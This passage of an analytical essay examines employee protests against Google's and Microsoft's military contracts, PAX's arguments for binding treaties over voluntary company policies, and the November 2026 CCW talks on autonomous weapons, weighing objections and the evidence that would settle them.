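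Protests at Google since the one over Project Maven have achieved much less than it did. The main target in 2024 was Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud services to the Israeli government and armed forces. That April, employees held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and California. Police made arrests, and Google dismissed about 50 people, according to the protesters. Pichai told staff that the office was not a place to fight over disruptive issues or debate politics.

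The two episodes are hard to compare directly because the 2018 signatories wrote a letter, while some of the 2024 protesters occupied an executive's office. Google said it dismissed employees for the disruption, not for their opinions, though some of those dismissed said they had only watched. Even so, employees considering a protest now knew they could lose their jobs for it.

Employee letters have not achieved much more. In May 2024 about 200 Google DeepMind employees asked the company to end its contracts with military organisations, arguing that this work went against the AI Principles. Time magazine reported three months later that they had received no meaningful response. Employees who opposed classified work in April 2026 could no longer appeal to the weapons clause, because Google had deleted it. Google entered the agreement despite their letter.

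The labour market is probably part of the explanation. In 2018 engineers were scarce and could easily find an employer that did no military work. Since then technology companies have laid off large numbers of staff, and most of Google's main rivals sell to the Pentagon, so a threat to leave for one of them is less persuasive. Military work has also become more important to the companies, since the largest cloud contracts of the 2020s are worth billions.

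Microsoft's decision to cut off the Israeli unit is a partial exception. Microsoft employees had been campaigning against its Israeli contracts for more than a year, and the company had dismissed several of them, including some who occupied Smith's office in August 2025. The decision came only after the Guardian's report, so the influence of the protests is difficult to separate from that of the press.

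Some workers have also begun to defend another company's restrictions. In March 2026 employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington appeals court, according to the court's docket on Clearinghouse. Less than four weeks later the court refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation while the case continued. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war.

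## Company policy or binding law

PAX has never treated company promises as a substitute for a treaty. Its argument starts from the fact that a company can easily withdraw a promise without anyone outside agreeing, and the staff who relied on it may learn of the change only afterwards. Google deleted its weapons clause in this way, and Meta and OpenAI loosened their restrictions. Even a sincere promise does not bind the next chief executive, or the one who made it if a rival starts winning contracts.

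Many policies also restrict the supplier and leave the customer alone, as Google's clause did with defence ministries that rented its servers.

A company can close that gap by writing limits into its contracts, as Anthropic did, but the customer can then choose another supplier. The Pentagon rejected Anthropic's conditions on 27 February 2026, and OpenAI signed a contract within hours, according to *The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for opposing killer robots. Europe must respond* (Goutbeek, 2026). Anthropic's refusal to drop its conditions still inconvenienced the Pentagon, which had to replace Claude. If every leading supplier had refused, the Pentagon would have had to negotiate or do without. But each supplier gains by accepting terms that the others refuse, and a law would remove that gain by holding all of them to the same limit.

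PAX concludes that states must set the rules. This is convincing for companies that compete under the same government, but less so across borders, because a treaty binds only the states that join it, and those states then have to impose it on their own companies. A treaty that the United States stayed out of would not bind Google or OpenAI, though Congress could still bind them by passing a law.

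States can go back on their promises too. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. But leaving a treaty is slower and more public than changing a company policy. A state that wants to leave the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) must give a year's notice, and if it is at war when the year ends, it remains bound until the war is over. Company policies have no such provision, and companies have the most to gain from dropping them during a war.

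### Why PAX still wants company policies

A published policy gives outsiders and employees a standard to hold a company to. Journalists could confront Microsoft with its own ban on mass surveillance, and Google DeepMind employees appealed to the AI Principles in 2024, without success. A policy may also keep a company out of autonomous weapons while states are still negotiating. Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's 2018 pledge likewise called for laws against autonomous weapons and promised to hold themselves to a high standard in the meantime.

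PAX and Privacy International wrote in 2026 that states "bear the primary responsibility" for international rules, but that companies, investors and financial institutions also have responsibilities. They based this on international norms on business and human rights, under which companies should carry out human rights due diligence. This means looking for harm that their products and customers might cause to people, trying to prevent or reduce it, and checking whether their measures work. A cloud provider, for example, would ask a military customer what it intends to run before signing a contract, and ask again when the customer goes to war. The norms apply whether or not a treaty exists, but in most countries no court will enforce them against a company that sells software to an army.

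Voluntary policies could make law look less necessary. PAX reduces this risk by asking companies to hold back "until necessary international rules and effective safeguards are in place", which makes it clear that the policy is a stopgap.

### The 2026 demands

The demands that PAX and Privacy International made in June 2026 go well beyond what PAX had asked of the technology sector in 2019.

| | 2019 | 2026 |
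|---|---|---|
| Technology | Autonomous weapons | Autonomous weapons and other AI for the use of force, including decision-support systems |
| States | Lead the way to a ban | Negotiate a treaty with two bans and rules for other autonomous weapons; adopt a moratorium on AI for the use of force |
| Companies | Make a public commitment, review projects, forbid use in autonomous weapons by contract, inform staff | Stop supplying these systems until there are rules and safeguards, publish a policy, write limits into contracts, carry out human rights due diligence |
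| Investors | No request | Adopt policies on military AI and require guarantees from the companies they finance |

One of the two bans would cover weapons that people cannot use with meaningful human control, and the other weapons that target people. In the remaining category, "other autonomous weapons", the term has the wider meaning used in the treaty talks, whereas PAX normally reserves it for weapons without such control. The UN describes autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, which includes a ship's defences against incoming missiles. A crew can keep meaningful control over these defences by deciding when to switch them on and what they may fire at. The treaty would permit them, subject to rules of that kind.

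Investors influence companies differently from employees. A pension fund can ask the board for a guarantee without knowing what a particular engineer is building, and it can sell its shares if the board refuses. However, it can't check the guarantee any better than PAX can, and a fund that sells shares in Nvidia or Microsoft will easily find a buyer. In their summary of the demands, PAX and Privacy International ask nothing of tech workers and do not repeat the 2019 request that companies inform their staff, even though PAX turned to the technology sector because of a staff protest.

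The most important change is the extension to decision-support systems. A commander still formally approves each target, but that approval may mean very little if the software proposes targets faster than anyone can check them. PAX now names the Maven Smart System, Palantir's successor to the Project Maven software that Google once worked on, as a flagship of the American drive towards automated warfare "with few constraints". The moratorium PAX now wants would cover this system, although Project Maven fell outside PAX's definition of an autonomous weapon in 2018.

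Other groups have taken a similar position. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026), published the same month, asked companies and states to stop providing AI for the "military kill chain". It argued that this use of AI makes attacks faster and larger, and makes it harder to hold anyone accountable for them.

The wider demand is harder to apply than the old one. Software that proposes a target is clearly "for the use of force", and software that plans refuelling is not. A language model that summarises intelligence reports could be either, depending on how an officer uses the summary, which the supplier will often not know. A moratorium could also do harm, because armies would continue to choose targets without the software, in some cases with less information about where civilians are. PAX answers that the moratorium would end once rules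 and safeguards exist, but this does not help civilians in a war already under way.

### What states decided in November 2026

PAX called 2026 a "unique opportunity" to open treaty negotiations, and votes at the UN gave some reason for hope. In November 2025, 156 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly's disarmament committee. Five states, including the United States and Russia, voted against it, and eight abstained. The next such resolution won 163 votes, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. These resolutions are not binding, and a state can vote for one without wanting a treaty.

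Since 2024, a group of government experts within the CCW had been working on "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). This mandate left open whether the result would be law. The group's chair told a United Nations preparatory meeting that the experts had adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the agreed text as a definition of these weapons and a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

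The CCW's review conference met in Geneva in November to decide what should follow. In a video message, UN secretary-general António Guterres urged delegates to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", Deen reports in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted one. They proposed to negotiate it within a year, according to *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's report. Halfway through the conference, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 states in favour, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

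A majority was not enough, because the CCW works by consensus and any of its 128 parties can block a decision. On 21 November, after an all-night session, the conference gave the experts a weaker mandate. The experts are to "elaborate by consensus" an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only at the end whether to make it a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

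Accounts differ on who was responsible. The Guardian and Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) stressed Russia's opposition, while JURIST and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also named the United States. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs these weapons. The United States preferred voluntary norms.

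Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the result as a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots objected to the delay. Thöni has a point, because the experts may now draft the instrument itself, whereas before they could only assemble its elements. But the states that blocked a treaty mandate in 2026 can also block a binding protocol in 2028. The Guardian noted that the CCW has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years.

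The moratorium has even less diplomatic support. The CCW experts deal with autonomous weapons, and states discuss other military AI separately under a General Assembly resolution. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) was a briefing for the informal exchanges on this subject in Geneva in June. These exchanges do not yet have a mandate to draft a treaty. Even a strong CCW protocol in 2028 may therefore leave out the decision-support systems that PAX added to its demands.

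### Objections to PAX's position

Many defenders of military work believe that elected governments should decide how to fight, within existing law. That law forbids attacks on civilians and attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm, whatever weapon an army uses, and commanders can be prosecuted for breaking it. On this view, a new treaty would add little and would restrict only the states that obey treaties.

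PAX replies in part that governments may not want to respect the existing limits, and it cites Hegseth's contempt for "stupid rules of engagement". Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) likewise took the rejection of Anthropic's conditions as a clear sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. This argument concerns one administration, and a government that ignores the present law might ignore a new one. Most states in Geneva made a better argument, that the people who wrote the laws of war did not have automated targeting in mind. This matters because the Pentagon demanded "any lawful use", which can include autonomous weapons as long as no law forbids them as such.

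The appeal to elected governments also seems compatible with binding law. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) argued in an editorial that Congress should issue binding rules on AI in war instead of leaving the matter to Hegseth and a technology executive. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, first issued in 2012, called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. But the directive is an internal policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite about as easily as Google rewrote its principles.

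Anduril accepts the need for rules but thinks they should govern how armies use autonomous systems, not how companies develop them. This view has merit, because the same drone may be under close human control in one operation and almost none in another, depending on a software setting or the commander's orders. A ban on development could also stop work on missile defences or on navigation software useful to rescue services. PAX's treaty partly accommodates the objection, since it would regulate the use of many autonomous weapons and ban only some. PAX wants companies to stop both developing and selling the weapons the treaty would ban. Once an army owns a weapon that can attack without approval, the only safeguard left is an order not to use it that way, and an army that is losing a war will be tempted to change the order. But because software settings are easy to change, inspectors would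 find a ban on development as hard to verify as a limit on use.

The most difficult objection for PAX is that a treaty may not bind the countries that matter most. The General Assembly could start negotiations by majority vote and so avoid a veto in the CCW, but Russia and the United States could refuse to sign the treaty. Most of the companies that PAX profiled in 2026 are American, so the treaty might not apply to them.

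PAX hopes that a treaty would still strengthen the norm of human control, and earlier weapons bans give this some support. Textron, the last American maker of cluster bombs, announced in 2016 that it would stop producing them, although the United States had never joined the 2008 treaty against them. Textron cited the political difficulty of getting foreign sales approved. However, cluster bombs were a small business, while AI is worth far more to its makers. Customers could also tell that they were buying a weapon, and a treaty could hardly attach the same stigma to a cloud service that hospitals also use.

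Some businesses want governments to legislate. Alex Caccia of Animal Dynamics asked for this in reply to the 2019 survey. The German industry federation BDI, which represents a much larger part of the economy, has also supported international law on autonomous weapons. Such companies have a commercial reason to want a law, because it would protect those that refuse to work on these weapons from losing business to those that accept. Caccia considered it futile to halt development, a view close to Anduril's, but was close to PAX on the need for law. A company can therefore support a treaty without accepting all of PAX's programme.

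### Evidence that would help to decide

The Pentagon's move away from Claude offers a test of the claim that a company which refuses will be replaced. If the new suppliers deliver the same functions on time and without conditions, PAX is right that one company's refusal achieves little. Long delays, or similar limits in the new contracts, would show that company policy has more effect than PAX thinks. It would also help to know whether the other six companies that PAX rated "best practice" in 2019 have kept their commitments, since the best-known reversals come from very large firms that could win a lot of military business.

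Whether existing law is enough depends on what happens after an unlawful attack involving AI. Investigators would need to establish who relied on the software, what that person knew, and whether a court or a military superior held anyone responsible. The case for new law is weaker if they can regularly do this. But if officers blame the software while its makers blame the officers, the majority in Geneva is right that there is a gap in existing law.

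For decision-support systems, the most useful evidence would be military records of how long commanders spend on each proposed target and how many they reject. A commander who approves nearly everything within seconds exercises little control, unless the proposals are almost always correct. Researchers would also need to compare civilian casualties in similar operations with and without the software. Armies hold nearly all of this information and have little reason to publish it.
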